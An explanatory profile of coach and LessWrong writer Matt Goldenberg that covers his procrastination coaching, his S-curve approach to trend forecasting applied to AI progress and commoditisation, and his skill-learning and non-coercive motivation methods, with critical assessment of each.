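# Matt Goldenberg (mr-hire): coach and LessWrong writer

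## Who is Matt Goldenberg, and how did he come to LessWrong?

Matt Goldenberg is a coach who works on procrastination and emotional change. He writes on the forum LessWrong as mr-hire about trend forecasting, skill learning, motivation, running organisations, and AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). Public information about his career comes mostly from his own posts and interviews, plus a few short biographical introductions by hosts and colleagues. Hardly any of it has independent confirmation.

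LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on both subjects, started it in 2009, and his long series of essays, the Sequences, became its shared reading. The rationalist community is the loose network of people who gathered around the forum. They try to catch errors in their own thinking, and many worry that AI could end humanity. A large share of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area, especially Berkeley.

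The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches the community's methods at in-person workshops on thinking and acting more effectively. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session, CFAR's staff acknowledge that they also do a lot of recruiting and teaching for AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but say they would not be happy doing only that. Someone who came to a workshop to improve their own life would therefore meet people who wanted to save the world, and Goldenberg liked both aims.

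### From college to the Bay Area

In *Is it bad to coerce yourself to do unpleasant things?*, a 2022 episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, Goldenberg said that he had dropped out of college because of procrastination about ten years earlier, which would be around 2012. He then spent years trying books, coaches, to-do systems, calendars, software and willpower. He said that none of it helped much until he noticed that he had picked up from somewhere the idea that he had to make himself do things.

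Goldenberg attended his first CFAR workshop during those years, though *Matt Goldenberg's Short Form Feed*, his running collection of small posts on LessWrong, gives no date. He writes that he felt he had found his people, who cared about saving the world, self-improvement, understanding their own minds and connecting with others. A few months later he moved from Portland to the Bay Area. It is unclear whether he followed the usual route of reading LessWrong before attending a workshop.

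The move went badly, at least socially. In Portland he had met people at events and invited the ones he liked to his own dinner parties and meetups. In the Bay Area he tried for the first time to win acceptance from an existing group, partly because he saw its members as allies in changing the world and assumed he needed them all to like him. He kept switching between trying to be popular and speaking openly, because the two conflicted. He came to think many others in the community felt the same frustration. He stopped trying to win acceptance and went back to his old method, which he described as making "my island" and inviting the people who wanted to be there.

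One commenter replied that a shared interest in rationality does not guarantee that people click, and guessed that most self-described rationalists come for the company, so somebody who comes for other reasons will feel out of place. This commenter advised finding or building a congenial subgroup, and hoped that this would be easier in the Bay Area. Goldenberg answered that joining a subgroup had never worked for him, and that if he was going to build his own circle, he saw no reason to restrict it to rationalists. A Bay Area native disagreed with the commenter's hope, saying that it would be nicer to find or build such a group somewhere with saner house prices and a saner local culture, and that having just moved to the Bay Area was a poor reason to want it to happen there. Another reader had considered the same move and decided against it, partly out of the same worry about fitting in.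 In that reader's experience, picking up a random hobby and making friends through it had worked better than seeking out people with the right ideals.

One commenter asked whether it is hard to join any group, whether Bay Area rationalists are especially bad at friendship or just lack the social infrastructure, or whether Goldenberg had wanted a different culture from the one he found. Goldenberg answered that his own case was weak evidence, since he is not made to fit into communities and does much better building them. He still thought that the Bay Area community did "a fairly bad job" of welcoming people who want to join a community, and he listed three causes in no particular order: high rates of autism, a large gender imbalance, and "weird status dynamics". He offered no data for these causes, so they are one participant's impressions.

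In the same feed, Goldenberg makes a more developed complaint about how rationalists talk to each other. He borrows the business writer Stephen Covey's idea that maturity is a balance between courage (saying what you think) and consideration (weighing what it does to others), and argues that some rationalists have gone too far towards courage. He objects on grounds of truth as much as manners. Feelings rest on beliefs, he argues, so a person who may not say "the way you put this frightens me" will either leave or invent fake arguments against the claim, and the group will reason worse. One commenter broadly agreed, but distinguished refusing responsibility for uncharitable readings of your words from refusing responsibility for anyone's feelings, and said that defending the first need not excuse the second.

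He stayed on the forum despite all this. When someone wanted to be persuaded that LessWrong was worth the trouble, he replied that the site tries to please both people who want blunt criticism and people who want charity and kindness, and ends up in a middle ground that suits nobody and drives interesting writers away. But he added that the team impressed him, the site seemed to be improving, and he knew of no better place to make an idea common knowledge among rationalists.

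### Blackpool and the Athena Rationality Project

By the spring of 2019 Goldenberg was teaching at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England. EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, titled with the hotel's formal name, describes it as a nonprofit that provides room and board to effective altruists, people who use evidence to work out how to do the most good. In EA Hotel's *The Athena Rationality Workshop*, an announcement from May 2019, the hosts wrote that he had been in charge of teaching applied rationality there for the past few months. They also wrote that he had spent fifteen years working intensely on self-improvement, five years as a professional coach, and eighteen months running group workshops. He therefore ran his first group workshops in late 2017, but the announcement gives no start date for his coaching.

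The workshop ran from 7 to 10 June 2019 and was open to anyone. Participants paid what they thought it had been worth at the end (the cost price was £40). The workshop taught the Ease process, Goldenberg's step-by-step method for clearing up an internal block. Participants first learn to notice thoughts and feelings, then look for the root of the trouble and accept the present state of things. Next, in "alignment", they reconcile the parts of the mind that disagree, then check that the shift has not caused a new problem elsewhere. In the last two steps, they build habits and outside support around the solution, then reinforce them.

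*1st Athena Rationality Workshop retrospective*, by Linda Linsefors, is the only detailed account of the workshop by someone other than Goldenberg. Linsefors, an AI safety researcher staying at the EA Hotel, co-organised the workshop and, according to the hotel, also did some web programming for him. On average, participants estimated that the workshop was 9.5 times as productive as what they would otherwise have done. Their answers ranged from 0.5 to 50, so a few very high answers could account for the average, and it is worth little without a headcount. The retrospective's list of mistakes is more informative. Goldenberg was about to fly back to the United States, so the team had only a few weeks to plan, and it finished the schedule the day before the workshop. There was too much material and too little time to practise or rest. Some of the mentors were badly prepared; about two thirds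 of the content was new to Linsefors, who spent most of the workshop learning it instead of helping others. The team hoped to run a shorter version that October or November, but it is not established whether it did.

Goldenberg drew a similar lesson a few weeks later, writing that the workshop had gone well but had covered too much, and that he doubted it could change people consistently in the real world. He began reworking the material into small mental habits that he could teach online, and asked LessWrong readers to try them. His call for volunteers, *Overcoming akrasia procrastination volunteers wanted*, offered free places to the first few groups, and the places filled. In return, participants would spend 30 minutes a day for seven days on the course, about a third of it on teaching and the rest on practice.

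Akrasia is the philosophical term for acting against your better judgement, and rationalists use it for procrastination and related problems. For the course, Goldenberg collected about 18 mental strategies from introspection, self-help books, scientific reviews and interviews. He split them into seven lessons and spent about 50 hours taking people through them one at a time. After more research, he expanded the course to 25 strategies in ten lessons and tested it for roughly another 50 hours. That is a fair amount of contact with users for a one-man course, but Goldenberg himself judged what worked, and he describes no comparison group.

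The Athena Rationality Project produced two prototype apps. The first, the Virtual Akrasia Coach, turned the roughly 25 habits into a flowchart that walks the user through a work session. If the user feels overwhelmed, bored or unsure of the next step, the program offers the matching habit. Goldenberg built it with Spencer Greenberg's tool GuidedTrack.

He reported that about 10% of people found the anti-procrastination coach useful in every session, 10% when they were procrastinating, and 10% when they wanted to practise the habits. The rest either did not find it useful or thought it would be useful but tended not to open it. If the three groups do not overlap, about 70% of the people who tried the coach got no regular use from it. He did not say how many people these figures covered or how he had counted them. Before the first tests, he had also predicted that the coach would not be very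 useful to anyone who had not taken the lessons, but the announcement does not give separate figures for people who had taken them.

Some readers wondered how 25 separate skills could fit with a theory, popular among rationalists, that akrasia is a conflict between parts of the mind. Goldenberg replied that the skills prevent the conflict. If one part of you wants to start a task and another dislikes uncertainty, you can let them argue it out, or you can make a habit of always knowing your next action so they have nothing to argue about. A LessWrong essay, *There is No Akrasia*, similarly argues that the community treats akrasia as one "thing" and would do better to drop the word and be more specific.

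The second app installs and removes habits using what CFAR calls TAPs, plans that tie a trigger to an action, such as putting on running shoes when the alarm rings. The user adds each new plan to a queue. When a plan reaches the top, the app plays a "conditioning session" of audio exercises that include visualisation, mental contrasting (picturing the goal alongside the obstacle) and memory reconsolidation (in which a reactivated memory can be changed for a time). The user then reports how often they carry out the plan. These check-ins become less frequent as the habit takes hold, following the spacing principle behind flashcard software, and the app schedules extra audio when a lapse looks likely. At 10% mastery, the user imagines how the habit might fail and adds new habits to the queue to prevent that. At 100%, the check-ins stop.

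Goldenberg called this app "quite ugly and hacky" but found it useful himself. He charged a refundable $2.99, mainly to attract more committed users than the coach had drawn. That is a sensible way to find testers, but it would make any later success rate hard to compare with the coach's. He published no figures for the app at launch.

### Procrastination Playbook and MAPLE

During the Covid-19 pandemic the business was called ProcrastinationPlaybook.net. The notes to *Just Do It, with Matt Goldenberg*, an episode of the podcast Do Explain, introduce him as a coach and teacher there who taught people to process their emotions and build steady motivation. The course very likely grew out of the Athena lessons, given its subject and the order of events, but he does not state the connection. He also planned a podcast around the lessons, with each episode breaking down one skill. He recorded conversations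 for it, including one with Michael Smith, a co-founder of CFAR who had since left, and offered free coaching to listeners who would let him use the recordings. It is unclear whether any episode came out.

By April 2022 he was also head of marketing at MAPLE, the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, a Buddhist-inspired training centre in Vermont. Clearer Thinking introduced him by that title and as the creator of Procrastination Playbook. He spoke of his coaching practice in the present tense, so he seems to have continued it alongside the marketing job. When asked for an example of working without self-coercion, he described losing focus that day on a template for a MAPLE marketing project. He also used the task to show how he deals with boredom, tracing his reasons for doing it from the organisation's growth to the survival of humanity.

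That is the last firm date in his working life, and his current occupation is unclear. Little is known about the time before Athena either. In a post on disagreement, he mentions a "previous startup" whose members agreed on what to do but not on why, so they diverged in many small decisions about how to do it. He does not name the company or say what it sold. None of the biographies explains the handle mr-hire.

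### The posts

His longer writing on LessWrong falls into rough periods, though many of the short posts are undated. He wrote the earliest group during his stay in Blackpool, around early 2019. In a list of what its residents produced in its first ten months, the EA Hotel credits him with five LessWrong posts, including one on forecasting trends with S-curves and one on the 3 Books Technique for learning a skill. From mid-2019 he wrote mostly about personal change. He covered the habits of the procrastination course, then perfectionism, why productivity systems stop working after a while, and whether most people would benefit from non-coercive motivation, which means getting things done without forcing or shaming themselves. He also wrote short posts on organisations and group culture during this period.

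More of his later writing is about AI. He has shared research on how neural networks learn features, relayed Peter Thiel's dismissive remarks about the Bay Area rationalists, and suggested that people investing for rapid AI progress should look beyond chip makers to electric power. He has also defended MAPLE against a critic who called it a "high-control group", arguing that it does neglected and badly needed work on existential risk.

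## How does he use S-curves to forecast trends and AI progress?

Goldenberg posted *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* on LessWrong on 23 January 2019 because he kept seeing what he thought were mistakes in how rationalists reasoned about trends and innovation. An S-curve describes growth that speeds up through positive feedback, then levels off as it meets a constraint. He warns at the start that innovation and business research is notoriously poor, but he is impressed that researchers with very different methods keep finding the same shape.

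### Feedback, constraints and the next curve

When a new product spreads by word of mouth, every user can recruit more users, so growth accelerates. It slows when it meets an obstacle, such as price or difficulty of use. If somebody removes the obstacle, growth accelerates again and a new S-curve starts on top of the old one. Goldenberg thinks people mistake the early part of the curve for an exponential that will go on forever, then decide that growth has ended when it slows, although it may only have met an obstacle that somebody will remove.

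He recommends *Invisible Asymptotes*, an essay by a former Amazon planner, for understanding how this works. Amazon asked customers why they did not order more often and non-customers why they did not order at all. Both groups blamed shipping fees. Amazon tried free shipping on orders of $25 or more, but customers then ordered less often because they waited until their baskets reached $25. Prime, which lets people pay for shipping in advance, removed the obstacle, and demand jumped.

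Sometimes nobody breaks the constraint. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog essay on S-curves (sigmoids) in AI forecasting, gives the airspeed record as an example. Three or four generations of engine each improved until they reached a limit, and a better one replaced each until the last, the ramjet. It reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to build anything faster.

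Goldenberg separates two kinds of S-curve. A diffusion curve shows how many people have adopted a technology, idea or practice. An evolution curve shows how much it has improved on some desired trait, such as the speed of computer hardware. Word of mouth drives diffusion, and barriers such as price limit it. Growing expertise drives evolution, which is limited by some basic assumption in the design that only a further innovation can change. Each curve can affect the other, since faster hardware may open a new market and new users may suggest improvements. But they have different feedback and different constraints, so they need not level off together. Television sets, for example, kept improving long after nearly every household had one, so a saturated market doesn't show that a technology has reached its final form.

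### The patterns and the mistakes they guard against

The curves alone tell a forecaster little about what comes next, so Goldenberg adds seven patterns from writers on business and innovation.

Everett Rogers divided adopters into innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. Knowing which group is adopting a technology now helps a forecaster guess what would speed up or slow down the next step. Geoffrey Moore's "chasm" is the gap between early adopters, who tolerate a lot, and the more demanding early majority. A technology can stay in the chasm for years while its makers solve several problems. Goldenberg uses both ideas to argue against dismissing a technology because only a small, odd group uses it. Most technologies that spread widely went through that stage, so he considers this weak evidence against a technology, even one that has been stuck there for a while,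 like cryptocurrency. He thinks a long stall after the chasm is better evidence of saturation. His argument is reasonable, but a forecaster also needs to know what share of niche technologies ever leave the niche, and he gives no figure.

In Simon Wardley's pattern, a technology goes from a prototype to custom-built versions, then to competing products, and finally to a commodity, when the products are nearly interchangeable and companies sell them like a utility. It is therefore a mistake to assume that people will keep making money from a technology the way they do now, and Goldenberg gives machine learning as an example.

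In another pattern, an invention starts out simple, becomes complicated as its makers cover more uses, and becomes simple again when they reduce it to its essentials. The simplified version can then become a component of further inventions. Someone who sees increasing complexity bring diminishing returns may call the invention a dead end when it is only halfway along its curve.

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation explains how a small firm can beat a large one. The leading product keeps improving on one trait to satisfy its most lucrative customers, until it exceeds what most buyers need. A rival that is worse on that trait but better on another, such as software that is less flexible but easier to use, can then win the ordinary buyers. The theory is a reason not to assume that the biggest player must win, although Goldenberg concedes that disruption is much rarer than ordinary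 improvement.

The Gartner hype cycle describes how the media inflate expectations beyond what a technology can do yet. Goldenberg argues that nearly all popular technologies were once overhyped, so past hype is poor evidence against a technology. He admits that he knows this pattern only in passing and has not read the book he recommends on it. The last pattern is the Windermere buying hierarchy, in which makers work first on functionality, then on reliability, convenience, and price. This order is a reason not to reject a technology as too expensive before anyone has seriously tried to make it cheap.

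Nearly all of these mistakes involve giving up on a technology too soon. The patterns can therefore help correct hasty scepticism, but they also make it easy to excuse a technology's problems, since a stalled technology may be in the chasm and an expensive one may just be early. Goldenberg guards against this by counting such objections once a technology is late on its curve. Forecasters therefore have to know how far along the curve it is, which is very hard to tell from the data.

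### Why early data hide the ceiling

The post has no formula. The standard S-curve in mathematics is the logistic curve:

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t0 is the midpoint, where the curve reaches half of L and growth starts to slow. Suppose two technologies both have k = 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint of 5, while the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint of 7.3.

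| Time t | L = 100, t0 = 5 | L = 1,000, t0 = 7.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 91 |
| 10 | 99 | 937 |

The curves are about 5% apart at t = 2, which ordinary measurement error could hide, but at t = 10 one is more than nine times as high as the other. They start out so close because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost exactly the exponential L·e^(−k·t0)·e^(kt). You can estimate the growth rate k and the starting size L·e^(−k·t0) from early data, but you can barely separate the ceiling L from the midpoint t0. If you raise the ceiling tenfold and delay the midpoint by ln 10, or about 2.3, the starting size stays the same.

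### Is the idea falsifiable?

A LessWrong moderator curated the post (featured it for a wider readership) because it explained complex ideas briefly and accessibly. A reader asked how to tell when a trend is not made of S-curves, how the curves help with prediction, and whether any of this is falsifiable.

Goldenberg conceded that innovation research is hard to falsify and prone to just-so stories, but he defended S-curves on the grounds that many researchers had found them independently. Rogers measured ownership of technologies such as radio and television, the engineer Genrich Altshuller went through thousands of patents, and Wardley plotted the frequency of news stories about software. Goldenberg also called S-curves a "fake framework", meaning one lens among many, which deserves more weight when a situation has strong feedback and clear constraints. That is a reasonable way to use a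 rough model, but it makes the model almost impossible to refute, because he can explain a failed prediction by saying the model deserved less weight in that case.

The agreement between researchers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were mostly looking back at technologies that had already succeeded. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) cites Goldenberg's post as an example of trend forecasting with these curves, then argues that fitting a curve to a finished history is much easier than forecasting from part of one. Early data contain information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling, and the reverse is true after the midpoint. Some families of curves have identical early stretches but different ceilings, so even infinitely many perfect early measurements could not determine the ceiling.

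Bad forecasts of this kind tend to put the slowdown close to the present. Predictions of peak oil did so for decades while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide; by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues also point out that estimates of the ceiling made before the midpoint drift towards twice the current level, and suggest usually treating such an estimate as a lower bound.

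Their argument weakens Goldenberg's use of Rogers's groups. Early data come entirely from innovators and early adopters. If the majority behaves differently, a forecaster cannot tell from those data when growth will slow or where it will stop. The forecaster may know that a majority exists but still not know how large it will be.

Sandberg and colleagues' remedy is to learn as much as possible about what drives the growth and what limits it, which is close to Goldenberg's own advice. In one simulation, they made 500 estimates of a curve's ceiling, each from five noisy points before the midpoint. The true ceiling was 1. The average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did, though any single estimate was much less certain. Goldenberg had agreed with a commenter that it is key to recognise constraints before they take effect. The same commenter noted that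 an unexpected constraint may come first. You may expect bacteria to grow for six hours until the food runs out, and find that their waste starts killing them after three.

At the end of 2020, the post came up in LessWrong's annual review of older posts. One reader with forecasting experience called it "a gem" and wished he had read it ten years earlier. Another found it light on evidence, and a third liked it but did not think it essential enough for the year's collection. Goldenberg agreed that it was not ready. He thought he had been naive to expect that explaining a model would correct people's errors, because new models do not automatically change old beliefs. He also thought the post needed specific examples of reasoning that goes wrong without the models, and that its one such example had made the most impact.

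He then revised it, so he probably added most of the "common mistake" notes after the review. They are an improvement, but they describe types of bad argument without giving any real examples of forecasts that went wrong.

### A forecast that AI would level off

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates AI systems' "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a system completes half the time. METR found that this had grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted a single sigmoid to METR's data on the 15 leading models. Their curve put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper in February 2026.

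The next model released overtook their curve, and Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of repeated forecasts that solar power was about to stop accelerating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists time horizons of about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February. In May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Much like the worked example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when a logistic curve is fitted to data from only its left side, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

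The joke is unfair to the paper. Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They also built a second model that closely resembles Goldenberg's overlapping curves. It multiplies one S-curve for base models by another for reasoning, the training that teaches models to work through a problem in steps. The midpoint is November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. This model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough.

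METR's plot doesn't show whether that happened, because it ended with Mythos in May. But by November, newer models had moved to the top of a separate capability index from the research group Epoch AI, so progress had not stopped.

The shape of an evolution curve also depends on the trait and unit chosen to draw it, which Goldenberg does not discuss. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept the exponential growth in METR's plot but find that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

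The failed forecast supports his warning against declaring the end of a trend and doesn't undermine his distinction between diffusion and evolution. But it weakens his hope that S-curves can prevent surprises. Stacked curves allow for another breakthrough but provide no way to predict when it will come. For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. This default is crude, but it produces a forecast that can be proved wrong. Counting from 2019, it predicts roughly seven more years of rapid AI progress, with a 22% chance of less than two.

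### Has machine learning become a commodity?

Goldenberg's clearest prediction about AI is in his note on Wardley's stages. He expected machine learning to "eventually be commoditized and become a utility", whereas analyses he had seen assumed it would remain a market of competing products. He did not say when this would happen, and the note may come from the revision rather than the 2019 original.

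Prices have moved the way he would expect. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Nils Lehr, commenting on the estimate, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be subsidy.

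Falling prices don't make a product a commodity unless it is also nearly interchangeable with its competitors. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, which are harder to train for. On either estimate, a company that stops improving its model will soon have rivals selling much the same thing.

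The leading labs still earn a lot of revenue from selling products. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million as of May 2026, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. These figures don't account for costs, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter alone. But customers would not pay this much if they thought the models were interchangeable.

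Both things can be true because the price of a given ability falls fastest just after the ability appears, by 66% a quarter at the start and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly predicts that open models will take over more of the repetitive automation work while closed labs keep an advantage elsewhere. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading labs' models are getting cheaper too. Those lower prices may protect the labs, but they also push down the price of any fixed level of ability, as Goldenberg's prediction requires.

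AI that was at the frontier a year ago is close to a commodity, but the newest AI is not. Goldenberg wrote, in answer to a February 2019 LessWrong question about markets for computing, that a service can become a utility once people understand it well enough that its underlying design will no longer change and break customers' products. The newest AI does not yet meet that condition.

AI does not fit the Windermere hierarchy neatly either. Price should come last, but it is falling fast while functionality is still a problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

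### Power or chips?

In June 2024 Goldenberg posted a question on LessWrong titled *Good ways to monetarily profit from the increasing demand for power?* Most investment advice for a world of rapid AI progress was about AI companies or makers of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He had become convinced that power would be "much more of a bottleneck than GPUs" and therefore even more valuable. He did not mention S-curves, but he was looking for the next constraint, as his post on them recommends.

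More than two years later, in November 2026, Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips still outstripped supply. Power may well be scarce too, but a lasting shortage of chips counts against the view that power would be a much tighter bottleneck than chips.

His inference from "bottleneck" to "more valuable" is weaker still. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its annual operating costs at $0.9 billion, and attributes 60% of the total cost of ownership to servers. A missing grid connection can stop the whole project, but most of the money still goes on hardware. Investors would also have to find a company that can charge for the scarcity. One commenter doubted that there was an easy way to invest, because governments regulate power generation and transmission far more heavily than chips. Another suggested a solar manufacturer, lithium miners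 and firms that build power grids.

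## How does he say people learn skills and overcome procrastination?

In January 2019 Goldenberg posted the 3 Books Technique on LessWrong, a method for learning the basics of a skill without being overwhelmed by advice. You choose three resources that treat the skill from different angles, plus one project or daily practice to use them on. Courses, videos or mentors can replace the books.

### Three books and a project

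The "what" book is a thorough reference work to consult when you get stuck. The "how" book gives step-by-step instructions. The "why" book explains the mindset and intuitions behind the skill, so you can handle situations the instructions don't cover. Goldenberg tells them apart by reading their reviews, including the complaints. For example, a reviewer who felt overwhelmed may have tried to read a good reference work from cover to cover.

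| Book | Praise to look for | Complaints to expect | His choice for procrastination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Thorough, helps in a pinch | Overwhelming, hard to know where to start | *The Procrastination Equation*, Piers Steel |
| How | Well structured, clearly thought out | Too rote, too little theory | *The Now Habit*, Neil Fiore |
| Why | Gives intuitions and real understanding | Impractical, no clear steps | *Replacing Guilt*, Nate Soares |

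His practice for procrastination is five pomodoros a day, which are timed stretches of work, usually 25 minutes, each followed by a short break. During each one you use Fiore's tools and Soares's attitude, and you open Steel's book only if you get stuck. For calculus, he combined a textbook by Serge Lang, Khan Academy's lessons and a series of explanatory videos, with Khan Academy's exercises as the daily practice.

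One reader expected the technique to work for welding or a programming language but doubted that it would help with a foreign language. Someone answered that a language has no obvious "why" book, and that three books wouldn't teach anyone to ride a bicycle, though they might help a competitive racer. Someone also suggested reading manga when learning Japanese, because it makes the language attractive and teaches some of the culture. For programming, one reader preferred to start with a project and then choose books to suit it. That order seems better for any skill where the learner doesn't yet know what they need.

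Readers mostly replied with their own sets of three books. One, who had not tried the technique himself, asked whether anyone had results to report. The technique is a sensible way to choose books, but the evidence that it helps people learn faster is Goldenberg's own experience.

### Interviewing people who can do it

Authors can only write down what they have noticed about their own skill, so Goldenberg also interviews people to find mental habits that aren't in books. He talks to several people who have a skill, several who struggle with it, and several who used to be bad at it and became good. He looks for the strategies that members of each group share. The people who improved are especially useful because they can describe what changed.

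A commenter on his feed doubted that people can report how they think. They may leave out a crucial step because it seems trivial to them. Or whatever causes their success may also cause the thoughts they report, in which case copying those thoughts wouldn't help. In the commenter's hypothetical example, picturing blue things makes people successful in love and also makes them think about fluffy kittens. Every successful lover would then report thinking about kittens, even though those thoughts didn't cause their success.

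Goldenberg agreed that the method probably has systematic biases. To reduce them, he imagines using each strategy himself to see whether it works, and he keeps only what several people share. He treats an instant or emotionless answer as a sign that the person is repeating a stock explanation. He also asks people to focus on one particular experience instead of theorising about themselves, and he borrows introspection exercises from several therapies. He wrote that some bias would remain, but not enough to make the interviews useless.

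These precautions help with careless reports. They do much less to keep him from mistaking a side effect of success for its cause, because the side effect could show up in every interview. To rule that out, he would have to teach a strategy to people who lack it and compare them with people who learned something else. He taught the strategies in the procrastination course but didn't make that comparison.

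In his interviews, he found that people who were productive and enjoyed their work wanted the outcome without reservation, felt resolved to do the task, found some play in it, connected it to their values, and felt that they were choosing it. He also sought out people who had overcome indecision, after a student pointed out that his course ignored it. He writes that indecisive people picture a decision as a fork in the road, where they can stand forever, while decisive people picture a railway switch ahead of a train they are already riding, so failing to choose is also a choice. Decisive people avoid constant stress by deciding quickly whenever their values and long-term plans are not at stake. He presents these as the only two shifts that separate the groups, which is a strong claim to base on interviews.

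### Why forcing yourself wears off

Goldenberg's main conclusion about procrastinators is that many try to motivate themselves with shame, fear or self-loathing. He recommends non-coercive motivation instead. The editor who introduced Pamela Hobart's *Non-Self-Coercive Productivity* described non-coercion as a small idea catching on among productivity writers, and named Michael Ashcroft and Tiago Forte as others who had written about it.

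In *Why Productivity Systems Don't Stick*, from January 2021, Goldenberg describes procrastination as a defence against actions that hurt psychologically. A new planner or a threatened fine may get you to act anyway, but the task still hurts. You learn that the planner leads to pain, so the first time you misplace it, you avoid picking it up again. He also argues that each act of forcing yourself builds resentment, until the resentment outweighs the force. He cites self-determination theory, in which autonomy is a basic psychological need.

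On Clearer Thinking, he described another problem with shame. He compared using it to loading a pair of scales so that not working hurts more than working. Once you start work, you have no reason to feel ashamed, so the shame fades and working becomes the more painful option again. You stop, and the shame has to build up from nothing. Constant shame doesn't solve this, because if nothing you do makes it go away, you have no reason to work.

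He also thinks that self-dislike leads to self-sabotage, and he asked listeners to test this on themselves. They were to picture somebody they dislike finishing every task and having a wonderful day, then picture the same for somebody they love. Many people feel some reluctance about the first. He argued that people who motivate themselves by self-loathing come to not want their own success. But the exercise is about other people's success, so it doesn't show that people who dislike themselves undermine their own.

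Another pattern involves what he calls shadow values, things you care about but won't admit to. Somebody who admires adventure and is ashamed of wanting safety will pursue adventure until the wish for safety takes over, then suddenly stay at home. To find a shadow value, he suggests listing your values and imagining a life that satisfies them all, for a day, then a month, then a decade. If you start to feel uneasy, you then ask what is missing.

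He applied this to perfectionism later that month. He says people are perfectionists to win approval or to satisfy their own taste or sense of who they are, and most have both motives but admit to only one. If you want approval, he suggests asking whose, and whether perfection is the best way to get what you want from them. It sometimes is, such as when an exacting boss will notice. If you are satisfying yourself, he suggests keeping your high standards but applying them to the amount of effort, so that the perfect effort is what the goal requires, with a little to spare. This is clever advice for somebody who polishes unimportant work, though they could become perfectionists about estimating effort too.

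One reader replied that guilt and worry about other people's expectations were alien to him. He said he kept polishing because stopping meant facing the uncertainty of making a new plan. Goldenberg classed this as overwhelm or ambiguity, which he treats separately, but acknowledged that he didn't know whether the reader's guilt was absent or hidden in shadow. A theory of hidden motives is hard to test if a person's denial of a motive can count as a sign that it is hidden.

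### Finding a reason to do the task

When a task feels like an obligation, Goldenberg has people complete the sentence "I should do this because I want…", check how the task feels now, and repeat the exercise on their answer until they reach something they care about deeply. One client wanted to learn more juggling tricks but wasn't making progress. After several rounds, the client realised that the appeal was delighting people and connecting with them. The client then studied a method for learning tricks and planned which ones to learn. Goldenberg watched the client learn several over the following months. He said other exercises had also helped, so the case doesn't show how much of the progress came from this one.

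The deeper value can also be a reason to do the task differently, or to drop it if it turns out to be a terrible way of getting that value.

He does recommend some constraints, such as software that blocks distracting websites, but he thinks people uninstall it when it feels like a wall. He prefers "gates". For example, you might type a string of random characters to open one video, or a longer one to take the day off, and the block returns the next morning. Removing the software has to be harder than getting through the gate. He says this lets your past self remind you while your present self still decides. This is probably his most practical suggestion, since it works whether or not his theory of motivation is right.

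He took a related approach with colleagues as head of operations at MAPLE, where everyone had a personal improvement plan. If somebody blamed an event or another person for a missed goal, Goldenberg asked what they could have done differently, what psychological pattern had stopped them, and how they could change it that week. In team meetings, by contrast, if a team resolved to try harder, he asked how it could change the process so that success didn't depend on anyone's effort or memory. The team meetings fit his views on coercion better than the individual ones, because it is hard to feel you are freely choosing a goal when your manager reviews it every week.

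### Greenberg's objections

On Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg wasn't convinced that self-coercion is bad. He said some part of him would always hate filling in a tax form, so surely he would always have to negotiate with himself. Goldenberg partly agreed but wanted to negotiate as little as possible. He suggested listing activities you enjoy and why you enjoy them, then adding those features to the chore. Somebody who likes competition could race their friends to finish their taxes. You could also pay an accountant, or swap chores with somebody who likes forms.

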